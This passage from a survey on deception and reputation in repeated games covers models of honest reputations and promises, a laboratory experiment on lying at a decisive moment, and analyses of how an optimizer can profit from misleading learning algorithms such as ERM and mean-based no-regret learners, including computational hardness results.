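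Pei finds that adding senders who never lie to the population can lower a dishonest sender's payoff when senders can only recommend an action. If some senders have such high lying costs that they never lie, moderately honest senders can get the full rewards of honesty by copying them. The moderately honest senders then lie less often, so a dishonest sender has fewer chances to lie without giving herself away. This effect disappears if senders can also announce their type at the start. These payoffs are for the sender's best equilibrium, and she may earn less in others. Pei calls the main result a proof of concept.

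### Promises, growing stakes and second chances

A player can also build a reputation for keeping promises. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, model a firm that announces what it will do in each period and then acts. An honest type chooses its promises strategically but keeps them whenever it can, while an opportunistic type may break them. Each customer buys once and sees only the current promise and whether the firm kept its earlier ones.

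Promises are useful because circumstances change. Suppose a firm earns 1 by supplying high quality when production is cheap and loses 1 when production is expensive. Production is cheap three quarters of the time, and customers buy only if they expect high quality. If the firm always supplies high quality, it averages 0.5 per period. If customers believe its announcements, it can promise high quality only in cheap periods, sell nothing in the others, and average 0.75.

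Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm of either type can secure almost this much in every equilibrium, provided there is some uncertainty about what the firm is able to do. Each possible set of available actions, including each action on its own, must occur some of the time, and the firm must usually know what it will be able to do when it makes its promise. Their 2020 working paper, *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei), shows that if every action is always available, customers may come to treat a promise of high quality as a sign of an opportunist. Even an honest firm then does best to promise low quality, and it sells nothing. Occasional constraints prevent this. If an inspection sometimes forces a firm to supply high quality, honest firms sometimes have to promise it, so customers can't dismiss every firm that does.

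The same constraints lead firms to break promises they meant to keep. In 1992 the manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses in newly acquired foreign businesses then wiped out the surplus. A company in that position has broken a commitment without lying. The theorem still holds if such accidents are rare. Its conclusion can fail if customers see the firm's entire history of promises and actions, because the firm must then also make the kinds of promises an honest firm would make.

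The players may also be able to choose the stakes. In the repeated seller's game, a lie is tempting when the current stake is large relative to those still to come. If the stakes grow by a fifth each round, a discount factor of 0.56 is enough to deter a lie that the buyer is certain to detect, compared with 0.67 when the stakes are constant. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) reaches a related conclusion in a model where the person taking the advice, rather than the adviser, has a reputation to protect. The adviser doesn't know whether that person shares his aims, as when a manufacturer recommends a retail price and the retailer sets her own. A retailer with different aims follows the recommendations for a while, because acting on her own preferences would reveal them and end the accurate advice.

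If the possible conflict is large and the retailer starts with a poor enough reputation, the best equilibrium for both sides starts with small stakes and raises them over time. The sharper the conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. Atakan and colleagues derive this result for players who respond to current reputation but not to other details of the past, and who coordinate on the equilibrium with the highest payoffs for both. Growing stakes keep people truthful only while larger stakes are still to come. In the two-round game, the strategic seller waited until the last and largest stake to lie.

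So far we have assumed that the injured party will carry out its threats. In the repeated seller's game, a boycott hurts the buyer as much as the seller, because honest trade was worth 0.5 a round to each of them. After a lie, both would rather forgive and start again. A seller who foresees this has less reason to fear being caught.

In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) study this kind of renegotiation between two patient players who meet indefinitely and learn the truth after each round. They rule out any equilibrium that at some point leaves both players worse off than they would be at another point of the same equilibrium. They prove that the receiver can then no longer get close to the payoff he would get if the sender were always honest and he always acted in his own interest. In a game with two states and two actions, the sender tells the truth, and the receiver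 compromises by sometimes choosing what she wants even though he knows it isn't best for him. To punish a lie, he sometimes chooses what she likes least, while she goes on telling the truth. Kivinen and Kuzmics give the example of a customer who keeps a trusted seller honest by paying a premium or occasionally buying something that doesn't quite suit him.

### An experiment with one decisive period

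During the Second World War, German intelligence took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending its reports to Moscow. Many of the early reports were accurate and important. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) suggest that the Germans wanted to keep Moscow's trust until a key moment, and they designed an experiment around the same situation.

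The game lasts 20 periods. In each, the sender sees whether the state is 0 or 1 and reports 0 or 1, truthfully or not. The receiver then tries to match the state by picking any number between 0 and 1, and afterwards learns what the state was. If he misses by x, he earns 1 − x² and a human sender earns x². She therefore earns 1 if he follows a false report completely and 0.25 if he picks 0.5. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a machine that always tells the truth, and the receiver isn't told whether he faces one. The tactic of interest is to tell the truth for four periods and lie in the fifth.

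Ettinger and Jehiel ran 23 sessions in Paris with 417 participants, most of them undergraduates. In the ten standard sessions, everyone played the game five times, with partners randomly rematched each time. Receivers knew what share of senders were machines and that human senders lied in about half of their messages, but not what the senders were paid for. The software enforced this average by giving each sender 9 to 11 false messages to use.

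Fully rational players would use the tactic sparingly. If most human senders told the truth until the fifth period, receivers would trust them early on, when a sender gains nothing by telling the truth, and distrust them in the fifth. The tactic would then lose money. In the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel calculate, a human sender is indifferent about when to tell her first lie and waits until the fifth period about 14% of the time. Receivers who have seen four truthful reports should become much more cautious in the fifth, but the results differed from these predictions.

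| Sessions | Equilibrium rate of the tactic | Observed rate | Receivers who grew more cautious only in the fifth period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 28% | 24% |
| Fifth period counts ten times | 18% | 19% | 30% |
| One sender in ten is a machine | 7.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 5% | 18% |

In the standard sessions, human senders stayed truthful until the decisive period twice as often as the theory predicts. This tactic earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, where an ordinary period is worth at most 100, while senders who lied earlier averaged 292. In equilibrium, the two should have earned the same. When the fifth period counted ten times as much, senders used this tactic about as often as predicted, but less often than in the standard sessions, although the theory predicts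 an increase.

The senders profited because most receivers treated the fifth period like any other. Among receivers who had seen only truthful reports, 57% had trust that rose or held steady through the fifth period. By then, however, a partner who had always told the truth was slightly more likely to be a human about to lie than a machine. The 24% who became cautious in the fifth period could expect 695 points over the five periods, compared with 615 for the 57% who stayed trusting.

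Ettinger and Jehiel explain this with a simpler way of reasoning. A receiver who knows that human senders lie half the time may assume that they are equally likely to lie in every period. He starts with odds of four to one that his partner is human. Each truthful report halves those odds, because a machine always tells the truth and he assumes a human does so only half the time. After four truthful reports, he thinks there is an 80% chance that he faces a machine and only a 10% chance of a lie in the fifth period. A sender who understands this will always wait until the fifth period to lie. If a quarter of the people in each role reason fully and the rest reason in the simpler way, the model predicts a rate of 27%.

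That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the figure of one quarter to fit the senders' behaviour. The receivers provide a better check, because the same figure predicts what share of them should turn cautious in the fifth period, and the observed shares were close to that prediction in most versions of the game. The model also explains why doubling the weight of the fifth period or halving the number of machines didn't make the tactic much more or less common.

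When the game ended with the decisive period, only 5% of senders used the tactic, close to the 3% that coin-tossing would produce. Removing the later periods should hardly have mattered for the choice. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that neither theory explains these sessions, and suggest that people may reason differently in a simpler game. Unlike the long game, the short games had no quota of false messages. A sender in the long game had to send about ten true messages at some point, so she gave up little by sending four of them at the start, and the quota may have encouraged the tactic.

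Some receivers learned to be careful from being deceived. In the last two plays of the standard sessions, 30% of those who had already met the tactic became cautious in the fifth period, compared with 3% of those who hadn't, although these groups were small. Receivers learned faster when they knew what the senders were paid for. In those sessions, senders using the tactic earned 375 and 386 points in the first two plays, against 298 and 257 for other approaches, but from the third play on the tactic had no significant advantage. But Ettinger and Jehiel expect such deception to remain profitable outside the laboratory, because newcomers keep replacing people who have learned to expect it.

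## How much can be gained by misleading an opponent who learns from past play?

The buyers and receivers discussed so far had to work out whom they were dealing with. In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, for instance, a receiver had to judge whether the sender was a truthful machine or a person waiting for the decisive period. Computer scientists who study repeated games usually assume a simpler opponent, one that ignores motives and expects future play to resemble past play. A player can mislead such an opponent just by acting in a certain way for a while.

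### An opponent that counts

Ahmadi and colleagues study count-based learners, which decide what to do next using only the number of times the optimizer has chosen each action. If c₁, …, c_k are the counts, the learning rule is a function f(c₁, …, c_k) that gives an action, or a probability for each action. The order of play makes no difference, so ten waits followed by ten takes leave the same counts as twenty moves that alternate between the two.

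ERM, the rule in the game of waiting and taking, is count-based. It gives each of its own actions b a score, which is the total that b would have earned against everything the optimizer has done:

score(b) = c₁ · u_L(a₁, b) + … + c_k · u_L(a_k, b),

where u_L(aᵢ, b) is the learner's payoff when the optimizer plays aᵢ and the learner plays b. ERM plays the action with the highest score and settles ties by a fixed order. This is the best thing to do if the optimizer draws every action independently from the same distribution, because the tally is then the best available guide to the next draw. Ahmadi and colleagues treat the learner as believing exactly that. The belief is false whenever the optimizer is following a plan.

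To measure what such a plan earns, they need a standard of honest play. They count play as non-deceptive if it follows a fixed mixed strategy that everybody knows. The most an optimizer can earn per round in this way is the Stackelberg value,

V = max over α of [ max over b in BR(α) of u_O(α, b) ],

where α is the optimizer's mixed strategy, BR(α) is the set of the learner's best responses to it, and u_O is the optimizer's payoff. If the learner has several best responses, the formula picks the one the optimizer likes most. The seller's 0.75 in the one-round game was a value of this kind. The deception bonus is what the best sequence of actions earns above it over T rounds:

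bonus = max over a₁, …, a_T of [ u_O(a₁, b₁) + … + u_O(a_T, b_T) ] − T · V.

Here b_t, the learner's action in round t, depends on all of the optimizer's earlier actions. Each of the optimizer's actions therefore earns a payoff now and changes the tally the learner will use later.

### Games with and without a bonus

One of the paper's examples amounts to a coin-guessing game. The optimizer shows heads or tails, and the learner guesses heads, guesses tails or sits out. If the learner guesses wrong, the optimizer gains 1 and the learner loses 1. If the learner guesses right, the payoffs are reversed. If the learner sits out, the optimizer gets nothing and the learner gets a payoff so small that it adds up to less than 1 over the whole game.

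An honest optimizer earns nothing in this game. If it announced that it would show heads 60% of the time, the learner would guess heads and the optimizer would lose an average of 0.2 per round. Its best option is to announce a fair coin, which leads the learner to sit out, so V = 0.

Against ERM, the optimizer can instead alternate, starting with tails.

| Round | Score of guessing heads | Score of guessing tails | Learner | Optimizer shows | Optimizer earns |
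|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | guesses heads | tails | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | guesses tails | heads | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | sits out | tails | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | guesses tails | heads | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | sits out | tails | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | guesses tails | heads | 1 |

In round 1 all three options have a score of zero, so the learner plays heads, which comes first in the fixed order. By round 3 the tiny reward for sitting out breaks the tie. The last two rows then repeat until the game ends, so the optimizer earns 6 points over ten rounds and 501 over a thousand. It can't do better, because after round 1 it wins only when it brings an uneven tally back towards balance. It loses 1 when it makes the tally more uneven, and earns nothing when the tally is even, because the learner sits out.

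Ahmadi and colleagues also give the optimizer a third action, which takes a prize from the learner if the learner is sitting out and otherwise earns nothing. The optimizer shows tails, then heads, and takes the prize in round 3. Sitting out now has such a low score that the learner guesses in every remaining round, and the optimizer knows each guess in advance. With a prize of 100 and ten rounds, the optimizer earns 109. An announced strategy would earn almost nothing, because the learner would stop sitting out if there were more than a tiny chance of losing the prize. The bonus has no upper limit because the prize can be any size.

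In other games the bonus is zero. Suppose the optimizer would earn 10 by playing Up while the learner plays Right, but the learner gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right whatever the optimizer does. No record of play can make Right look better, so ERM plays Left in every round. The optimizer's best reply to Left is Down, which earns it 1, the same as it would earn by openly announcing Down. An optimizer can profit from misleading a learner only if the learner's best action depends on what it expects the optimizer to do.

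### How large is the bonus in a typical game?

Ahmadi and colleagues measured the bonus against an opponent who always used ERM. They drew payoffs uniformly at random between −1 and 1 and averaged the results over 500 games for each setting. In the zero-sum games, whatever one player wins the other loses. In the general-sum games, they drew the two players' payoffs separately. They varied the number of actions in 25-round games and the number of rounds in three-action games.

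The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum games, where it was consistently low. As the number of actions increased, the bonus rose in zero-sum games but stayed roughly flat in general-sum games. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the gain per round hardly changed. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that deception tends to help in competitive settings and adds little where the players can cooperate.

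Much of the difference probably comes from how much an honest player earns. In random zero-sum games, the Stackelberg value averages zero because neither player has an advantage before the payoffs are drawn. In a random general-sum game, the optimizer can announce a single action and stick to it. The learner replies according to its own payoffs, which are independent of the optimizer's, so each announcement gives the optimizer a random payoff between −1 and 1. The best of these payoffs averages 0.5 with three actions and 0.82 with ten. Since no player can earn more than 1, deception can add little.

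These averages don't show how much deception would earn in a market or a negotiation, where payoffs aren't random. They also assume that the optimizer knows the learner's rule, can foresee the learner's every move, and can find the best sequence of actions, which is computationally hard in large games.

### What every no-regret learner concedes

ERM is an unusually rigid rule. Many learning algorithms randomise their choices and come with a guarantee about regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what its best single action would have earned:

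R = max over b of [ u_L(a₁, b) + … + u_L(a_T, b) ] − [ u_L(a₁, b₁) + … + u_L(a_T, b_T) ].

A learner is no-regret if R/T shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an optimizer playing such a learner can average as close to the Stackelberg value as it likes, without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. The proof assumes that the learner has no redundant action, meaning one that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

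To see why, suppose the seller calls 45% of her bad items good, instead of 50%. The buyer then gains an average of 0.05 per round by accepting whatever she calls good, and he forgoes that gain in each round he decides to refuse instead. If his total regret is R, he can have refused in only about 20R rounds. For a no-regret buyer, R grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so he refuses in a negligible share of them. The seller therefore averages close to 0.725, and she can get close to 0.75 by calling nearly half of her bad items good.

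The buyers in Best and Quigley's model limit the seller to what she would earn by being honest, because they think about why she has told the truth so far. A no-regret learner only compares what its actions would have earned, so lying at a steady frequency works almost as well against it as a binding announcement. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, use the Stackelberg value as their benchmark because the optimizer can secure it by playing one fixed strategy in every round. They also point out that this value is at least as high as the optimizer's payoff in any equilibrium of the one-shot game, so a player does at least as well against a learner as against another player who plans.

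### A build-up and a switch

Some learning rules also prevent the optimizer from earning more than the Stackelberg value, but Deng and colleagues showed that a large class of popular rules, called mean-based rules, does not. A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Formally, in a game of T rounds, if an action's total trails another's by more than γT, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Standard versions of algorithms such as multiplicative weights and EXP3 are both mean-based and no-regret.

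Deng and colleagues use a game in which the learner has three actions. The table gives the optimizer's payoff first. The learner's 0.1 in the top left cell stands for a small number that gets smaller in longer games.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

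The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But a learner that expects Bottom will play Middle, which gives the optimizer a payoff of −2. If the optimizer announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, Middle is the learner's best response. If it announces Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

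Now let the optimizer play Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest. The learner's scores develop as follows.

| After round | Score of Left | Score of Middle | Score of Right | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left and Right |
| 700 | −150 | −300 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Middle and Right |

During the build-up, the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing, the same as it would earn by playing honestly. After the switch, Left still has the highest score for about 50 rounds. Right then leads until the end, and the optimizer earns 2 points in each of about 450 rounds, or roughly 900 in total. Middle is the best reply to Bottom throughout the second half and the only action that would have protected the learner, but its losses from the first half keep the learner from choosing it. Right's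 score stays at zero throughout, so the build-up works by lowering Middle's score.

The gain depends on when the optimizer switches. If it switched after 300 rounds, it would win about 540 points by round 600, but by then later gains would have offset Middle's losses. If the optimizer then kept playing Bottom, it would lose 800 points over the last 400 rounds. If it switched after 700 rounds, it would win only about 460 points before the game ended.

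These figures assume a learner that always plays the action with the highest score. A mean-based learner may play any action when the scores are close, as they are at the start and around rounds 550 and 1,000, and the optimizer can lose points in those rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that these rounds become a negligible share of a long game, so the optimizer's average approaches 1 point per round, compared with 0 for honest play. The same plan works against every mean-based learner.

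An optimizer that played Top and Bottom at random with equal odds could never create this opportunity, because Middle's score would stay close to zero. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains more generally that an optimizer may profit by deliberately steering the learner into states that a repeated commitment would never reach. Mansour and colleagues attribute this to the learner's memory, which can keep its responses far from the best ones for many rounds.

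The same pattern occurs in auctions. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, recount a result by Mark Braverman and co-authors about a seller facing a mean-based bidder. The seller keeps prices low at first so that aggressive bidding builds up a good record, then raises prices. The bidder keeps bidding aggressively because of the earlier rewards.

In the three-action game the build-up costs the optimizer nothing, but luring an opponent is often expensive. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study a learner called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. It sees only the rewards of the actions it takes, and it ranks each action by its average reward plus an allowance that is larger for actions it has seldom tried. Their optimizer first makes one action rewarding for the learner and then exploits the learner's attachment to it. The plan beats honest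 play only if

(rounds of exploitation) × (gain per round) > (rounds of luring) × (cost per round).

"Learning When to Deceive in Repeated Games" compares deceptive and honest play in simulations. In games with ten actions per player, the deceptive optimizer earned less on average than the honest one. In security games, where a defender protects targets from an attacker, it earned slightly more. The paper also tests a game built to satisfy the conditions of its theorem. The optimizer gained about 0.28 points a round over 200,000 rounds if it returned to honest play once the learner stopped responding to the lure. If it kept exploiting, it finished behind, even though the learner had responded to the lure for a long time. The simulations are small, with 5 to 20 runs each, but they show that an optimizer can successfully lure the learner and still do worse than it would by playing honestly.

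### Why zero-sum games seem to give two answers

Deng and colleagues also prove that in a zero-sum game the optimizer can't average noticeably more than the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. Ahmadi and colleagues found their largest bonuses in zero-sum games, but this doesn't contradict the proof, because their learner uses ERM, which is not a no-regret rule.

Without the option of sitting out, the coin-guessing game is exactly zero-sum. ERM still guesses heads when the tally is even and tails when tails is ahead. The optimizer alternates as before and now wins every round. Over 10,000 rounds the learner loses 10,000 points, although it would have broken even by always guessing heads. Its regret is therefore 10,000, and it grows in proportion to the length of the game. Durmann and Kleber use a similar alternating sequence to show that any learner that acts on very small differences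 in score has this problem.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, state the relation for zero-sum games in general:

T · V ≤ optimizer's total under its best plan ≤ T · V + R.

The optimizer can always get the lower amount by playing its safest mixed strategy. The upper limit holds because the learner in a zero-sum game loses every point the optimizer wins, so the optimizer's bonus can't exceed the learner's regret. In the coin game against ERM, the bonus and the regret are both 10,000.

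A learner can reduce its regret by responding less sharply to its scores. Multiplicative weights plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × score), where η is the step size. With a large step size, even a small lead makes an action almost certain to be played, much as in ERM, while a small step size keeps the probabilities nearly equal until the scores are far apart. If the optimizer keeps alternating, the results over 10,000 rounds are as follows.

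| Learner | Chance of guessing tails when tails is one ahead | Optimizer's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.01 | 50.5% | 50 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.1 | 55.0% | 498 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 1 | 88.1% | 3,808 |
| ERM | 100% | 10,000 |

(Even at a very large step size, multiplicative weights would lose only half as much as ERM, because it tosses a fair coin when the tally is even, while ERM always guesses heads.)

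The optimizer still gains something from the smoother learner. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, show how an optimizer can average more than the value of the one-shot game against multiplicative weights. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find such surpluses across a family of smoothed rules. With a well-chosen step size, however, the total surplus grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. A game a hundred times longer yields about ten times the surplus, so the gain per round is about a tenth as large.

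The limit on the bonus doesn't apply to general-sum games like the one with Top and Bottom. A learner there finishes with roughly zero points, but it has almost no regret because playing Middle or Right throughout would also have earned zero. Durmann and Kleber confirm this by checking each phase of the game. The learner's regret guarantee still holds while the optimizer earns almost a point per round.

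### Is the bonus a measure of deception?

Ahmadi and colleagues chose an announced mixed strategy as their benchmark. They rejected a stricter one, in which a player announces every action in advance, because that player would be completely transparent but would lose badly in many competitive games. Randomising hides the next move, so earlier researchers often treated it as deception, with the bluffs in Kuhn's poker game as the standard example. Ahmadi and colleagues regard it as mere unpredictability. By their standard, a player known to bluff with one jack in three is not deceiving anyone, even though each bluff may win her the pot from someone who would have called had he seen her card.

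If the learner best-responded in every round to what the optimizer was about to do, the optimizer could never average more than V, because V is by definition the most it can earn against a best response. A positive bonus therefore proves that the learner failed to best-respond in some rounds and that the optimizer profited from it, but not that the optimizer caused those mistakes.

In the coin-guessing game, the optimizer arguably didn't mislead the learner. An optimizer that looked only one round ahead and picked the best reply to the learner's next move would earn the same 6 points over ten rounds as the best plan, and it would never give up a point to influence what the learner believed afterwards. The learner is also right that heads and tails appear equally often. Its mistake is to ignore their order, and the optimizer exploits that mistake but didn't cause it.

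In the three-action game, the optimizer causes the learner's mistake. After 700 rounds, 71% of its recorded actions are Top, but it is certain to play Bottom next. It also created that record on purpose. Against Left, Top and Bottom both give it a payoff of 0, so it has no immediate reason to choose Top. It plays Top to worsen Middle's record, and would go straight to Bottom if that record were already bad enough. This meets Ward and colleagues' test for intention, under which an agent intends an effect if it would have chosen differently had the effect already been in place.

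*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2024) defines deception as using privileged information to induce false beliefs in victims who remain oblivious, to their detriment or to the deceiver's advantage. In both games, the optimizer has privileged information because it knows the learner's rule, and the learner stays oblivious however often it loses. The optimizer induces a false belief only in the three-action game, so this definition also counts only that game as deception.

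The bonus can also be close to zero when the optimizer misleads its opponent. In the game of waiting and taking, the optimizer earned 50 points over ten rounds by making the learner expect a wait and then taking. It could have averaged just under 5 points a round, for nearly the same total, by announcing that it would take at random slightly less than half the time, because the learner's best response would then have been Right.

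| Ten rounds against ERM | Best announced strategy | Best reply to each next move | Best planned sequence | Deception bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-guessing game | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting and taking | just under 50 | 10 | 50 | almost 0 |
| Game in which Left is always better for the learner | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The bonus compares the planned sequence with the announced strategy. Comparing the planned sequence with the best reply to each next move would instead show how much the optimizer gains by planning ahead. This reverses the order of the first two games, because the planned sequence then gains 40 points in the game of waiting and taking and nothing in the coin-guessing game. Planning ahead isn't always deception either, but an optimizer that considers only the current round can't be trying to change what its opponent will believe later.

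The optimizer can also earn a large bonus, such as its 900 points in the three-action game, without hurting the learner. In that game, the learner earns about zero whether the optimizer misleads it or announces a fair coin. Durmann and Kleber therefore prefer to call mean-based learners predictable rather than exploitable, and they cite studies of pricing and other repeated games in which both players gain.

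## How hard is it to find the right moments to deceive?

The optimizers in the previous section mostly played the best possible sequence of actions. To find such a sequence, an optimizer has to predict how each action will change the learner's later replies, which can be hard even with complete information about the game. An optimizer that doesn't know how its opponent learns or what its opponent wants must also find that out during play.

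### When the best payoff now is the wrong choice

In the game of waiting and taking from Ahmadi and colleagues, an optimizer that takes the best available payoff in each round can miss most of the points it could earn. If the prize is 1,000 instead of 10, alternating between waiting and taking for ten rounds earns 5,000 points, while taking every time still earns 10. The short-sighted optimizer never sees the learner play Right, so nothing it observes suggests that it could earn more.

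Looking one round further ahead solves this game, because waiting and then taking earns more than taking twice. Zero-sum games against a no-regret learner don't require even that. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* proves that in these games, playing the best reply to the learner's next move each round earns almost as much as the best plan. Each such reply earns at least the Stackelberg value, and the learner's regret limits how far any plan can exceed it, as in the previous section. The short-sighted optimizer therefore trails the best plan by at most that regret, which is negligible per round in a long game.

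At the other extreme, Ahmadi and colleagues use prime numbers to construct games in which the optimizer must prepare for thousands of rounds. In a small version with the primes 2 and 3, the optimizer can play Red, Blue or Done, and the learner, which uses ERM, can play First, Second or Done. Each Red adds 2 to First's score and subtracts 2 from Second's. Each Blue subtracts 3 from First's score and adds 3 to Second's. The learner's Done gains a tiny fraction of a point each round, so it has the highest score only when First and Second are both at zero. The optimizer earns a large prize when both players choose Done and nothing otherwise.

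To bring the scores back to zero, the optimizer has to play Red three times and Blue twice, so it can take the prize in round six at the earliest. If it plays Done too early, it forfeits the prize, because the learner counts the loss that Done would have brought and never plays Done afterwards. With the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the optimizer has only five actions but must play 12,900 rounds without gaining anything before it can take the prize. If it plays one action too many, it has to wait another 12,900 rounds.

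No short repeating pattern earns anything in such a game, and an agent learning by trial and error would get zero payoff for 12,900 rounds. But an optimizer that knows the payoffs can easily find a profitable plan, even a very long one, by multiplying primes to work out how many times to take each action.

### A table of counts

Two actions and 1,000 rounds allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, far too many to check one by one. A count-based learner makes the search much smaller because it ignores the order of play. Let V(c₁, …, c_k) be the most that the optimizer can have earned after playing its first action c₁ times, its second c₂ times, and so on. Ahmadi and colleagues calculate it with dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones:

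V(c₁, …, c_k) = max over i with cᵢ ≥ 1 of [ V(c₁, …, cᵢ − 1, …, c_k) + u_O(aᵢ, f(c₁, …, cᵢ − 1, …, c_k)) ].

If the optimizer played aᵢ last, the count for aᵢ was one lower before that action, and those earlier counts determined the learner's reply f. The optimizer's total is the most it could have earned up to that point plus its payoff from the last action. The formula takes the largest such total over all possible last actions.

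In the game of waiting and taking with a prize of 10, the learner plays Right only if the optimizer has waited more often than it has taken. The table below covers up to four rounds.

| | 0 takes | 1 take | 2 takes | 3 takes | 4 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 waits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 wait | 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 | |
| 2 waits | 0 | 10 | 20 | | |
| 3 waits | 0 | 10 | | | |
| 4 waits | 0 | | | | |

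The entry for two waits and two takes is 20, the larger of two possible totals. If the last action was a wait, the optimizer already had 11 points from one wait and two takes, and the wait added nothing. If the last action was a take, the optimizer already had 10 points from two waits and one take, and the take added 10 more because the learner was about to play Right. The best total for a four-round game is therefore 20. In a three-round game, the best total is 11, from one wait and two takes, so a second wait is worthwhile only if there is a fourth round in which to profit from it.

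The amount of computation this method needs depends mainly on k, the number of actions the optimizer has, because the running time grows in proportion to T^k. For 1,000 rounds, the table has about 500,000 entries with two actions and 168 million with three. Five actions require more than 8 trillion entries, and ten require about 3 × 10²³, which no computer could fill in. In the game with four primes, the table would have about 3 × 10¹⁸ entries, although a few multiplications give the answer.

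If the learner remembers only the last m rounds, the optimizer also has to track the order of its recent actions, because the order determines which action the learner forgets next. With a memory of ten rounds, two actions give 1,024 possible histories and five actions give almost 10 million. A repeating pattern does work against such a learner. Ahmadi and colleagues show that repeating the best cycle loses at most a fixed amount compared with the best plan, however long the game lasts.

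For longer memories, a faster method secures at least half of the best total, provided the optimizer's payoffs are never negative. It divides the game into blocks of m rounds. Under the best plan, either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks account for at least half of the total. The optimizer can therefore spend one block filling the learner's memory with the most useful history, exploit it in the next, and repeat.

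### What the hardness results rule out

Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that no fast method can find a good plan against ERM in every game, unless a famous class of hard problems can be solved quickly too. They translate one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a game. A 3-SAT puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The task is to choose values that meet every condition.

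The optimizer has two actions for each variable, to set it to true or false, plus a Done action. The learner has one action for each variable, one for each condition, and its own Done action. With n variables, the game lasts n + 1 rounds. The optimizer gets a very large payoff if both players choose Done in the same round. With three variables, the learner's scores before the last round depend on the optimizer's first three moves.

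| The optimizer's first three moves | Highest score among the learner's other actions | Score of the learner's Done |
|---|---|---|
| Set each variable once and meet every condition | −4 | −3 |
| Set a variable twice | −2 or more | −3 |
| Set each variable once but leave a condition unmet | 0 | −3 |

The learner plays Done only in the first case, so the optimizer must solve the puzzle to win the prize. Three variables allow eight combinations of values, but fifty allow more than 10¹⁵. Dynamic programming doesn't help, because the number of actions grows with the number of variables.

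The theorem is that getting within any constant factor of the best total is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. A fast method that guaranteed even 1% of the best total in every game could also be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, along with many scheduling and routing problems for which decades of work have produced no fast method. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

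The theorem doesn't imply that an ordinary game is hard, because a guarantee has to hold in every game, including those designed to be difficult. Dynamic programming solves any game with two or three actions and a moderate number of rounds. The prize in the 3-SAT game is also extreme. With three variables, the optimizer can earn at most 16 points without the prize, so the prize must exceed 1,600 to rule out a 1% guarantee. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether zero-sum games remain hard if all payoffs are whole numbers that are small compared with the number of rounds.

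Other hardness results don't need a huge prize. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a plan that comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan against multiplicative weights, even when the learner changes its behaviour very slowly. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* extends this to a broad class of mean-based learners in general-sum games where no payoff exceeds 1. In its construction, the optimizer activates points in a network and then collects rewards from them, but activating two linked points makes the learner switch to an action that gives the optimizer nothing. To do well, the optimizer therefore has to find a large set of points with no links between them, which is another classic hard problem.

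By the theorem, a fast method can't always avoid losing a certain amount per round. In games where a large set exists, a plan built from that set earns at least four times that amount per round. But these games depend on exactly chosen payoffs, and it is an open question whether small random changes to the payoffs would make planning easy.

These results give little protection to a learner in a small game. In the three-action game of the previous section, the build-up and switch earned about 900 points over 1,000 rounds, and a person can work it out with pencil and paper. A deceiver benefits from any plan that earns more than honesty, even if it isn't the best one.

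### An opponent whose learning rule is unknown

So far, the optimizer has known its opponent's learning rule. Ahmadi and colleagues also consider an optimizer that has only a list of possible rules, all count-based with a memory of m rounds. If none of the rules is random, the optimizer can proceed by elimination. It plays m actions to which two of the rules would respond differently, and the opponent's reply eliminates at least one of them. With ten candidates and a memory of five rounds, this takes about 50 rounds at most.

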